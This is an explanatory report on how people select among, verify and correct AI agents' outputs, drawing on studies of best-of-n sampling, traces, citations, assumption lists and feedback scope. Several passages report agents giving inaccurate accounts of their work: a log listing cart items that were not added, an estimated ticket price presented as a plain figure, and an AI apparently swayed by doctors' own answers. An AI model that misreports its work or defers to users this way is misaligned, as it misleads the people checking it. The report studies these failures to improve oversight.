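If all four reports use the wrong year's order volumes, choosing between them can't correct the error. Their quality has a part they share and a part that differs, and only the second gives the buyer anything to choose from. If *c* is the correlation between the quality of any two versions, the formula becomes

gain = r × m(n) × √(1 − c) × σ

where σ now includes the shared part. In Landesberg's data, 81% of the variation in quality was between prompts and only 19% between answers to the same prompt, all of which came from Llama models. Setting *c* to 0.81 shrinks every gain to 44% of its former size. A buyer with *r* at 0.5 would gain 0.22 standard deviations from four versions and 0.31 from eight.

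There is some dispute about how similar models' answers are. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and measured similarity with a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. In 79% of cases, the similarity between answers from the same model averaged above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

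Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to the same request are bound to look similar on this measure. They found a typical similarity of about 0.7 even between answers that expressed different ideas, and 20–32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The answers are therefore less alike than their scores suggest, but some of the sameness is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers compared it to a river. Someone who drew four of those answers at random would get a river in all four about 42% of the time. Choosing between river metaphors may still yield a better-written one, but it doesn't help a person who wants a different idea.

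Rewording the request helps a little. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas didn't reliably increase. A second model can also help, provided it fails on different tasks from the first. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that the gain from mixing two models stays the same or shrinks as their successes become more correlated.

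The buyer can say directly how the versions should differ. They could ask for one comparison that finds the lowest total cost, another that finds the safest December delivery, and a third that splits the order between two suppliers. The reports would then differ on something that matters to the company.

### How people choose among AI suggestions

The arithmetic depends on people judging every version by the same standard, which they often don't. Anchoring is the influence of an early figure or example on later judgements. Wrong AI advice sometimes swayed the pathologists described earlier, even though they had made their own estimates first. A buyer who starts from an AI draft has no estimate of their own, and may judge the second and third drafts by how far they differ from the first.

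Designers have a related problem called fixation, in which they stay with a narrow set of ideas without noticing. *Inkspire* (2025) describes an experiment in which people designed a character to represent a chatbot. Those who used an AI image generator were more fixated than those who used an image search engine or worked unaided, and their ideas were fewer, less varied and less original. Variety can also fall across a group. *FocusGen* (2026) cites a study by Doshi and Hauser in which access to a language model improved individuals' creative work but made people's ideas more alike.

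People offered very different options may still choose similar ones. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) showed 50 people sets of eight posters, which the researchers had made by hand to control how much they varied. When a set ranged from very sparse to very busy, participants chose one of the two middle posters as their favourite 56% of the time, compared with 34% when the posters were similar and 25% expected by chance.

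Chen and Jiao suggest that people form an impression of the average poster and then favour posters close to it. But some people may prefer posters that are neither bare nor cluttered. The narrow sets also contained extra posters from the middle of the range that didn't count as middle choices, which would have lowered the 34%. Even so, if an agent offers one bold recommendation among several moderate ones, it makes sense for the buyer to read the bold one separately before comparing them.

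Having too many options can cause choice overload. In the psychology experiments summarised in *Candidate Set Size and Voting Behavior* (2026), people with more options are more likely to put off choosing, and they like their eventual choice less. According to *Decision-aware User Simulation Agent for Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), more options can make a decision worse by adding difficult trade-offs, although more information about each option can improve it. People who already know what they want cope better, which is another reason to write down a few criteria first.

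In *Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (2025), beginners who made music with AI often felt overwhelmed by the number of options. One team liked the fifth version of a beat so much that they didn't listen to the sixth or seventh. They may not have lost much by skipping them. If a listener's judgments correlate with actual quality at *r* = 0.5, the version they rate highest out of seven is on average less than a tenth of a standard deviation better than the one they rate highest out of five.

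Stopping early is riskier when the most valuable option is an unusual one. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that evaluators who face too many ideas rely more on mental shortcuts that count against novelty. It describes how Kireyev and colleagues tried to reduce the load, using data from 153 contests with more than 74,000 submissions. They combined a language model's ratings with experts' past ratings to decide which submissions to read first. A reader could then find every finalist after reading 28.4% fewer submissions than by sorting on the experts' average score. Most of the improvement came from weighting the experts' ratings to match what the contests' sponsors wanted, and little came from the language model.

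### Showing how the versions differ

Chat assistants usually present alternatives as separate blocks of text, so the reader has to remember one while reading the next. Putting them side by side helps with two short emails but not with eight reports. *Luminate* (2024), an early example of another approach, generates dimensions along which the results can vary and lets the user adjust them, according to *FocusGen*. For an email asking for a discount, the dimensions might be formality and firmness. A later tool, DesignWeaver, takes its dimensions from design documents, and another, POET, looks for dimensions on which a model's results are all alike. This could show a buyer that every draft so far has been apologetic.

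*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) organises alternatives by the decisions behind them. Four supplier comparisons might look quite different but differ in only two decisions that matter: which year's volumes to use and whether to count a discount that isn't yet certain. An interface that showed this would let the buyer make those two decisions and ask for one report that follows them, without reading all four comparisons.

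*Beyond One Output* (2026) found that when practitioners study many language model outputs at once, they think about what the outputs have in common, how much they vary and which ones stand out, while most tools show either a single output or an unstructured list. Its design goals include a compact summary of where the outputs agree and differ, with access to the original text. That access matters because outputs can agree and still be wrong, as when eight reports give the same price because the agent misread it.

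*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises designers to offer a few diverse options, highlight the differences and list the most likely option first. It also suggests selecting that option by default where this makes sense, so that people can finish without reading the rest. This is convenient for choosing a delivery address, but with several versions of a supplier recommendation, it would favour the first one, which a careful reader tries not to do.

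The information shown about each option also affects the choice. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025) had 156 students choose the best of 2, 8 or 16 AI-generated drone designs. The students saw pictures, performance data (numbers and charts), or both. They chose most accurately from the data alone. With pictures, they favoured conventional, symmetrical drones, even when an odd-looking one performed better. But the researchers had calculated the best design from the same kind of data, so the scoring favoured students who saw only that. Pictures might still help an engineer notice a weak joint that the data doesn't cover.

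Accuracy also fell as the number of designs grew. But each number of designs came with a different problem, and the chance of guessing correctly fell from one in two to one in 16, so not all of the drop is evidence of overload.

### Several attempts in coding tools

Coding tools have made it routine to ask for several complete versions of the same work. In June 2025, OpenAI's Codex began letting users run more than one attempt at a task. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N*, explains that users can request up to four attempts, each by a separate agent. The user can then review each agent's changes and apply one set.

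Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, gives the same task to several models at once. Each model works in its own copy of the project, so the attempts can't overwrite one another, and Cursor merges one into the main copy only after the user picks it. In Cursor's current design, another agent comments on how the results differ. A reply in the forum thread *Parallel Agents Don't Allow Selection* acknowledged that the earlier design had no way to pick a specific result. According to the conference organiser AI Engineer, users can also open and try each version of a screen or web page. For most people, trying the versions will be a better guide to quality than reading the code.

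These tools also give users more code to review. In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) says he was at first sceptical of running several agents because reviewing the output of one was hard enough. Some users ask another model to compare the versions. In the forum post *Codex Pro suggestion to the product team*, a user describes requesting four versions, pasting them all into GPT-5 and asking which best fits the original request. Landesberg's results suggest that this works better than choosing at random but will often miss the best version. Running the project's tests first takes less work and removes versions that plainly don't work before anyone reads them.

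Other approaches don't require the user to pick one version. In Coder's *Best of N*, a feature of its agent tool Mux, a parent agent waits for the separate attempts and produces one result from them. Ubuntu's *How to use workshops with AI agents* has the developer compare work by two different agents and combine the best parts. Combining versions can produce something better than any one of them, which picking one can't do. But the result is a new version that nobody has tested, and its parts may rely on conflicting assumptions.

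Developers have also found that attempts can be too alike. In *PatchFusion and the Pass@k-to-Pass@1 Problem* (2026), Vaughan notes that code changes from the same model tend to be similar, and suggests using models from different companies. The community guide *best of n solving* recommends choosing two or three distinct strategies before starting. For a slow database search, one agent might add an index, another reorganise the stored data, and a third keep frequently requested results in memory.

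One commenter in Cursor's forum thread *Cursor 3* finds comparing several plans most useful, and complains that the feature doesn't support this. Four plans take much less time to read than four finished programs and can still differ in the ways that matter most. The buyer could ask for three half-page plans, combine the best parts and have the agent write only one report.

### Rejecting them all

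A screen that asks which of four versions is best doesn't ask whether any of them is good enough. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives a formula for work that is either right or wrong, and it shows how much this second question matters. Let *p* be the chance that a version is right, *t* the chance that the reviewer accepts a right version, and *f* the chance that they accept a wrong one. If the versions are independent, the reviewer accepts each with probability

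a = p × t + (1 − p) × f

If the reviewer then takes one of the accepted versions at random, the chance of ending up with a right one is

(1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) × (p × t ÷ a)

The first part is the chance that the reviewer accepts anything at all, and the second is the share of accepted versions that are right. Suppose each version has a 20% chance of being right and the reviewer accepts 90% of right ones:

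| Reviewer | Ends with a right version | Ends with a wrong version | Rejects all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 30% of wrong versions, sees four | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Accepts 30% of wrong versions, sees eight | 42% | 56% | 1% |
| Accepts 10% of wrong versions, sees four | 48% | 22% | 30% |

Seeing eight versions makes the lenient reviewer more likely to accept a right one, but also more likely to accept a wrong one. This reviewer almost never rejects everything, because with enough versions something will look acceptable. The stricter reviewer sends all four back 30% of the time, and is more likely to accept a right version and less likely to accept a wrong one. All four versions are wrong in 41% of cases, so rejecting everything should be fairly common.

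Coding tools that keep each attempt in a separate copy make it easy to reject every attempt, since the user can delete the copies without changing the project. In a chat, the user has to remember that rejecting them all is an option. It helps to check each version against the essential criteria first, then compare only those that pass.

The reasons for rejecting the versions should guide the next request. If four reports fail in four different ways, another attempt may succeed, or the buyer may be able to combine the sound parts. If they all fail in the same way, they probably share a cause. For example, four reports may all use last year's volumes because the agent had no other figures, and the buyer should add the sales forecast to the folder before asking for a fifth.

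## Checking finished work: traces, citations and lists of assumptions

With the sales forecast in the folder, the agent writes a fifth report that uses the right volumes. The buyer still doesn't know whether the prices are right. The agent has finished, so the buyer has no more steps to approve or refuse, but does have the report and the trace, which is the record an agent shows of its steps, reasons, sources and screenshots.

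Traces are long, and most of their content is useless for checking. For *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through the complete records of 96 web tasks by hand. The agents took an average of 12.3 steps per task, but a reader needed only 3.1 of them to check the answer. The others included home page loads, abandoned searches and failed clicks. Sorting the useful steps from the rest took about 20 hours, or more than 12 minutes per task.

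A summary is quicker to read, but it can leave out the step that went wrong. In one of the 96 tasks, an agent had to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It chose the student filter, sorted by price and reported the first result, but it had searched in Highland Park, a different city. The summary "Searched for student apartments and sorted by price" would describe both this search and a correct one. A link to the website may not help either, because it often opens the page without the agent's search terms and filters.

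### Four visits to the aquarium

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies of how people check an agent's finished work. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

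In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits in a year. The calculation is simple:

saving = 4 × (2 × adult ticket + five-year-old's ticket + two-year-old's ticket) − cost of the passes

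Ten of 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. The formula multiplies that price by four, so an estimate that is $5 too high adds $20 to the saving. Three of the six participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer. The other three had a plausible dollar amount, and nothing in the amount itself showed that part of it was a guess.

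The task also had more than one reasonable answer. Ticket prices varied by day, and three participants wanted to handle this differently, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. Washington residents paid a different price, and the agent assumed the family lived elsewhere. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching. The agent couldn't get the resident prices for either of them.

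That assumption seems to have come from the layout of the website. On the aquarium's site, residents have to tick a box, which the agent didn't do. The Seattle Children's Museum lists all its prices on one page, and there the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington. A family from Seattle might not think to mention where they live, so only someone who reads the trace closely would find the mistake.

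The trace can also be wrong. Another task was to add a pizza to an online shopping cart, and one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log recorded three items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. This was the only failure in nine attempts at the pizza task. In the third task, collecting tuna recipes, five of ten attempts were wrong, mostly because the agent hadn't scrolled through a section whose heading was visible on the screen.

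Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues chose tasks that sometimes caused errors, so ten failures in 12 isn't a general error rate for agents. How participants handled their doubts is more informative. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website, said this rather defeated the point, and decided to trust the answer anyway. Another saw that a recipe was missing and considered five out of six good enough, which may have been a sensible decision or a case of criteria drift.

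### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter versions of the trace. The first was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second was a paragraph that explained the answer and cited screenshots, which the reader could open by clicking on underlined phrases.

The third, called a specification, consisted of a list of requirements and a list of assumptions. A requirement is something that must be true for the answer to be correct. If the user wants a train fare for Friday, for example, the agent must have searched for Friday. A tick appeared beside each requirement the agent had met. An assumption is a choice the agent made that affects the answer but is hard to foresee, such as assuming that the family won't bring guests to the museum.

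Participants looked at finished tasks and decided whether each answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. They could still open the full trace.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
| Paragraph with citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

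The lists did best, but people took over two minutes longer with them than with the other displays. They opened the full trace eight times when they had the lists, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Several found the lists confusing because they couldn't see how the items fitted into the agent's work. Part of the lists' advantage may therefore have come from the extra time people spent investigating.

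Each display was tested with its own set of three tasks, so the lists may also have had easier ones. Even if the tasks were identical and the displays equally good, a gap as large as the one between 9 and 15 would occur by chance about one time in seven. The study is a good reason to try lists of assumptions, but it can't show how much better they are than a flowchart.

Participants' written explanations of their decisions are more useful than the percentages. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the agent's steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct."

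A reasonable process is weak evidence because wrong answers often have one too. A sensible person would find the aquarium's prices, multiply by four and subtract the cost of the passes. An agent that guesses the youth price follows the same plan. How much a piece of evidence should change the reader's mind depends on how much more often it accompanies right answers than wrong ones:

new odds of being right = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the answer is right ÷ chance of seeing it if the answer is wrong)

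Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process raises the chance that the answer is right only from 50% to 53%. Now suppose the agent can point to every price on the aquarium's own website for 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Seeing those prices raises the chance from 50% to 82%. These percentages are made up, but they illustrate why a reader should check the prices rather than the flowchart.

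The mere presence of evidence also reassured people. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had evidence for "all the criteria that I can think of". A person who hasn't thought about residency won't notice that evidence for it is missing. A list of assumptions can help by making the choice explicit, and two participants used the assumptions to find errors.

### Green check marks

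In the third study, the researchers combined the lists with the full trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unclear whether it had, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking on an item showed the relevant passage and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this display and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

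| | Ordinary trace | Combined display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |

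People caught the same number of errors with both displays but were about 40 seconds faster with the new one. The small improvement in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a reviewer with limited time could have rechecked the answers they felt unsure about. With the combined display, people were about equally confident in both cases, so feeling unsure no longer helped them choose which answers to recheck.

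The check marks probably contributed to this. The researchers added them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent had wrongly reported as met also got a green check mark. Software that reads a trace could easily do the same. If an agent misreads a price, a check mark based on its record repeats the mistake but looks like a second opinion to the reader. One participant complained that the marks made the system seem "100% confident". Another expected to check a few requirements in everyday use and feel reassured by the rest.

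People also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, by redoing the arithmetic or comparing the text with a screenshot, and missed errors elsewhere in the process. In the aquarium task, this would mean checking that the estimated price had been correctly multiplied by four.

The study was too small to rule out a useful improvement. With 24 wrong answers per display, the results are consistent with the combined display raising or lowering the share of errors caught by up to 28 percentage points. The 95% interval for the time saved on caught errors also includes zero. The rise in confidence when people accepted a wrong answer is barely distinguishable from no change and is based on 11 judgements with each display.

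The hand-made annotations also add some uncertainty, because software would probably highlight the wrong passage now and then, which could make a real version of the display less helpful. But many participants repeated the task themselves in a browser, which may have hidden a benefit for people who wouldn't do that at work.

*HANSEL* describes a system that avoids the problem of hand-made annotations by using a language model to pick out the web pages that the agent's answer relied on. The system then reopens those pages with the agent's searches and filters in place and highlights the relevant parts. A user who notices "Highland Park" where it should say "Detroit" can change it on the page and see the correct results.

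Fourteen people tried this on eight tasks, half of which the agent had got wrong. On tasks they got right, they took 130 seconds on average, compared with 168 seconds when they had source links and the full trace. They submitted the right answer 82% of the time with the new system and 75% without it, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable. When the agent had been wrong, they corrected it in 19 of 28 cases with the new system and 17 of 28 without it. Their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7.

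So two teams testing different displays both found that people worked faster and felt more confident without reliably becoming more accurate. The time saved is still useful. But the software behind *HANSEL* found only 86% of the pages that mattered, and some participants checked only that the agent had done the expected things, not whether it had done them correctly.

### Citations that nobody opens

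When the finished work is a written report, citations often take the place of a trace. They only help if the source supports the claim and somebody checks that it does. Checking means opening the source, because a distorted citation looks the same as an accurate one. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that 30.6% of the citations in answers from AI systems with web search distorted their sources.

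Even people whose job includes checking references often don't do it thoroughly. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of 30 peer reviewers said they didn't, and 80% had never suspected a fake reference in a paper they reviewed. Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) generally assumed citations were right until they came across a mistake. One said finding a mistake would change their view of the paper.

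This suggests opening a few citations early, before the report has made a good impression. If 30.6% of a report's citations were distorted, three picked at random would include at least one distorted citation about two times in three, and five would do so 84% of the time. The buyer should also open the sources for the claims that the recommendation depends on, because a random sample could miss them.

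Citations can make checking worse if people treat them as proof that an answer is correct. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) points out that people who do this miss a chance to notice that something is wrong.

### Evidence without a verdict

A much larger experiment at Google DeepMind tested which kinds of information help people check a claim. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge whether sentences written by an AI system were accurate. They built an AI assistant that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning, gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of the assistant's output, including one group that saw none. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence.

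Only the combination of search results and selected quotations reliably improved overall accuracy. When the assistant's verdict was right, people who saw this evidence judged 79.3% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When its verdict was wrong, the figures were 64.0% and 61.5%, not a reliable difference.

When people also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy rose to about 85% on sentences the assistant had judged correctly. But on sentences it had misjudged, they did worse than they would have without help. The researchers had warned participants in several places that the information could be misleading, so a warning evidently isn't enough.

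Earlier research supports this. According to a review in *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), explanations often make an AI system seem more reliable even when the explanations are wrong. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that explanations don't reduce overreliance by themselves. People need a reason to engage with them, or must find engaging with them easier than doing the task. A quotation that takes ten seconds to read meets the second condition better than a page of reasoning.

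Another way to withhold the verdict is to show more than one possible answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. When the model was right, people who saw its top two answers were 17.4 percentage points more accurate than people without help. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically reliable. Jain and colleagues showed people one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate". This avoided overreliance but didn't help people when the assistant was right.

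The benefit of evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round with people from the same pool, those without help judged 82.7% of a broader set of sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the difficult sentences, the search results and quotations no longer improved accuracy, and people who saw everything, including the verdict and confidence, were less accurate than those with no help. A display that helps new reviewers may therefore hinder experienced ones.

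The buyer can apply this without new software. An agent's report usually starts with its recommendation, so the buyer could ask for the table of prices in a separate file, with the page of the quotation it came from beside each price, and check that table before reading the recommendation.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Some tools require reviewers to complete their own evaluation before seeing the AI's. *DOCUEVAL*, by Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025), describes one such tool for evaluating documents such as research papers and grant proposals. Once the reviewer has finished, the software shows the two evaluations side by side and highlights the differences. For each criterion, it also provides the AI's reasons, excerpts from the document and any relevant rules.

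The comparison should direct the reviewer's attention to the points in dispute, and it records what the reviewer thought beforehand. But the researchers demonstrated the tool on only one research paper and reported no results from users, so they haven't shown that it prevents overreliance.

Other studies suggest that judging first gives only partial protection. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimate of the share of tumour cells before seeing the AI's, and the researchers measured how far they then moved:

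weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the expert ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The average was 0.51, so an expert who had estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically settle on about 30%. Experts moved towards the AI's estimate whether this made their own better or worse. Averaging two opinions can be sensible when both are about equally reliable, but a reviewer who always splits the difference with the AI isn't using the evidence to decide which is right.

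In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 doctors, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if doctors use AI before or after making their own diagnosis. One group could consult a customised version of GPT-4 from the start of each case. The other wrote down a diagnosis and next steps before seeing the AI's analysis, and could then revise them. The first group scored 85%. The second scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards, and the final difference between the groups wasn't statistically reliable.

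The doctors who saw the AI's answer first did reliably better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who judged first. The AI's answers scored slightly higher on average than either group's, so following its advice usually helped. Judging first could still be a good idea, because it is supposed to help most when the AI is wrong, and the trial didn't plant errors.

The doctors in the second group pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently first, but the researchers saw signs that the doctors' answers had influenced its analysis. A buyer who wants a second opinion should therefore write down their preferred supplier somewhere the agent can't see it. Otherwise, the agent may agree because it was influenced by the buyer's choice.

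### Questions that make people stop and think

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think about something before they can continue. Buçinca and colleagues found in an experiment that this reduced overreliance on AI advice more than explanations did, but people disliked the designs that worked best. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) later tried cognitive forcing on longer work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*.

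In the study, 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried over into the draft. Participants rated how ready the work was, answered questions about the plan, then rated the work's readiness again and wrote feedback.

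The questions varied by group. One group chose a step and identified an assumption behind it. A second picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically reliable, but the difference between the assumptions group and the group that only clicked "Proceed" was not, so this doesn't show that asking about assumptions is better than asking nothing.

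Ghosh and colleagues also report an analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks. In that analysis, the assumptions group had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback that the "Proceed" group had, whereas in the simple comparison the assumptions group was the most accurate. The effect of planted errors also changes direction between the two analyses. One possible explanation is that accurate and inaccurate feedback were coded the wrong way round in the adjusted analysis, in which case it would favour the assumptions question. They describe the two rankings as consistent and don't resolve the contradiction.

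Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although they accepted flawed work most often when asked it. Asking people whether they like a prompt to think is therefore a poor way to judge whether it helps.

The buyer can still ask what a report assumes, since this takes only a minute. It makes sense to ask before reading the agent's own list of assumptions, which may leave one out. In the experiment, a language model wrote the questions and suggested answers, although participants could also enter their own.

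### Showing what the agent didn't find

An agent that can't find a youth price should report this, and the display should make it hard to miss. One participant in the second Microsoft study preferred the lists because they showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other two displays suggested "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any". The yellow question marks in the third study were added partly in response to such comments, but they were one of several changes, so the study can't show whether they helped.

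An empty display can also reveal that an answer lacks evidence. Zhang, Hwang and Nam describe an agent that had to find the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia. It answered using information already in the model rather than from any web page. Their system would show no evidence pages for that answer, which should make a user suspicious, but they didn't test this case with users.

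People also need a way to say that evidence is missing. In the second Microsoft study, participants could answer that the information was insufficient, which was a correct answer for some tasks. In the third study, they had to choose yes or no. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) compared people who could consult a language model with people who couldn't, and found that AI advice made people less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate.

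The buyer could require every figure in the supplier report to have one of three labels: "quoted", with a page number; "estimated", with the method; or "not found". The agent could still mislabel an estimate as a quotation, but the buyer could quickly discover this by checking the cited page. The buyer should also be free to say they can't yet tell whether to accept or reject the report.

### Checking against an independent source

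A trace shows only the path the agent took. A participant in the second Microsoft study objected that this forces the reader down the same path, saying "we cannot validate by other sources". Participants in the third study worried that the agent had missed better sources, which they couldn't find by checking the ones it had used.

Participants in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* said they already used web search to check important answers, and the paper proposes a button that opens the user's question in a search engine. The button's value would depend on whether users can recognise a good source. The search might also return the page that misled the agent, or an AI-generated summary of it.

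A convenient display may discourage people from looking elsewhere. In the study of *HANSEL*, people who had source links and the full trace often repeated the agent's work in a separate browser, and in 24% of their correctly answered tasks they went there first. With the new display, nobody did, and people finished half of their correctly answered tasks without leaving it. This saved time and could be why they felt more confident. None of these studies compared people who had to consult an independent source with people who didn't, so how much this requirement helps is unknown.

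Software can independently check some AI work against reliable data that existed before the AI began. In *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026) propose this for medication instructions that a language model rewrites in plain language. Their design compares the new text with the dose, timing and method in the patient's medication data. It flags contradictions and missing safety warnings, which a person must review before the patient sees the text. They have built the system but report no user results.

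The original quotations are the buyer's independent data, and the buyer can use the totals to decide which figures to check first. If the recommended supplier is €400 cheaper than the next one, a doubtful €30 delivery fee can wait until the buyer has checked an estimated €1,500 pallet charge, which could be wrong by more than €400. The supplier's sales office is probably the quickest independent source for that charge.

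## Giving feedback at several levels, from one sentence to the model itself

The supplier's sales office says the pallet charge is €1,462. The buyer passes this on to the agent, but the new table still shows €1,500, because the agent rounds every amount to the nearest hundred euros. Rounding can mislead in a close comparison. Totals of €18,449 and €18,451 would appear as €18,400 and €18,500, a difference of €100 instead of €2. So the buyer writes, "Don't round these figures."

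The agent now has to work out what "these" covers. The buyer may mean the pallet charge, the whole report, everything they ask for today or every report from now on. If the company behind the agent trains on conversations like this one, the correction could also affect how it responds to other users, including those doing unrelated work.

| What changes | What the user does | What the system stores | When it takes effect | Whom it affects | How to undo it |
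|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage | Edits the text or comments on it | The new text, and in many programs the old text too | At once, or when the agent acts on the comment | Readers of this document | Restore the old text |
| The whole output | Asks for a new version, or rates this one | The new version, or the rating and usually the conversation | Within minutes for a new version; a rating leaves the output as it is | Readers of the new version | Go back to the earlier version |
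| The session | States a rule in the conversation | The message, as part of the conversation | From the next reply | This user, until the session ends | Withdraw the rule or start a new session |
| Later tasks | Writes a standing instruction or lets the assistant remember | A note that the assistant reads before later tasks | From the next task | This user, or a whole team if they share the notes | Edit or delete the note |
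| The model | Rates outputs or allows training on conversations | Ratings and conversations, as possible training data | When a retrained model comes out, if ever | Everyone who uses that model | Opt out of future training; a trained model keeps what it learned |

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer send a rating to the company, which may use it to train a later model. Pressing one normally doesn't change the answer itself, so the buttons' position is a little misleading.

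### Where one correction becomes too broad

If the buyer replaces €1,500 with €1,462, only that cell changes. The agent will round again in next week's report, because it has no record of the edit unless somebody shows it the edited file.

If the buyer asks for the whole report again with exact figures, the agent also corrects the totals, which the buyer wants. But it changes the sales forecast from "about 61,000 boxes" to "61,437 boxes", which is more precise than a sales forecast can be. The correction is already too broad at this level, because the buyer objected to rounding amounts that a supplier had quoted, and the forecast was never exact.

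A second attempt isn't always better. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied what happened after people complained to older chatbots. An automated scorer, given the complaint, rated the next answer higher than the original only 58% of the time.

The buyer's sentence stays in the conversation and can influence everything that follows in that session. That afternoon, the buyer asks for a three-line message to the managing director and gets "we will spend €54,318.62 on boxes", where "about €54,000" would have been better. If the buyer realises that the earlier sentence is the reason for the cents, one more sentence can withdraw it.

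This is harder to work out weeks later. Suppose the assistant has saved the note "The user doesn't want figures rounded". The note isn't limited to quotations or supplier comparisons, so the assistant also applies it to travel times and flour forecasts. If the purchasing team shares its notes, a colleague will find cents on every slide of a presentation and not know why.

At the level of the model, a company might collect many comparisons in which people preferred exact figures. A model trained on them could then give decimals to a pupil who only asked for a rough distance to the Moon.

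The buyer can avoid most of this by writing down the condition: "In supplier comparisons, copy quoted prices exactly. Round estimates and label them as estimates." The buyer can safely keep that rule for later tasks because, unlike a thumbs-down, it includes where it applies.

### How much each form of feedback says

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down answers one yes-or-no question, so it carries at most one bit of information on average. If a share *p* of ratings are positive, the average information in a rating is

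−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

A positive or negative rating carries an average of one bit of information only when both ratings are equally common. If 90% of ratings are positive, the average falls to 0.47 bits. Picking the best of four reports carries up to two bits. Like a single overall score, neither includes a reason.

An edit shows the exact fix but not the rule behind it. Someone who changes €1,500 to €1,462 may dislike rounding, have negotiated a lower charge, or have found a mistake in one cell. A comment can state the rule, but the agent then has to work out the fix, which is hard if the comment is as vague as "make the costs more reliable".

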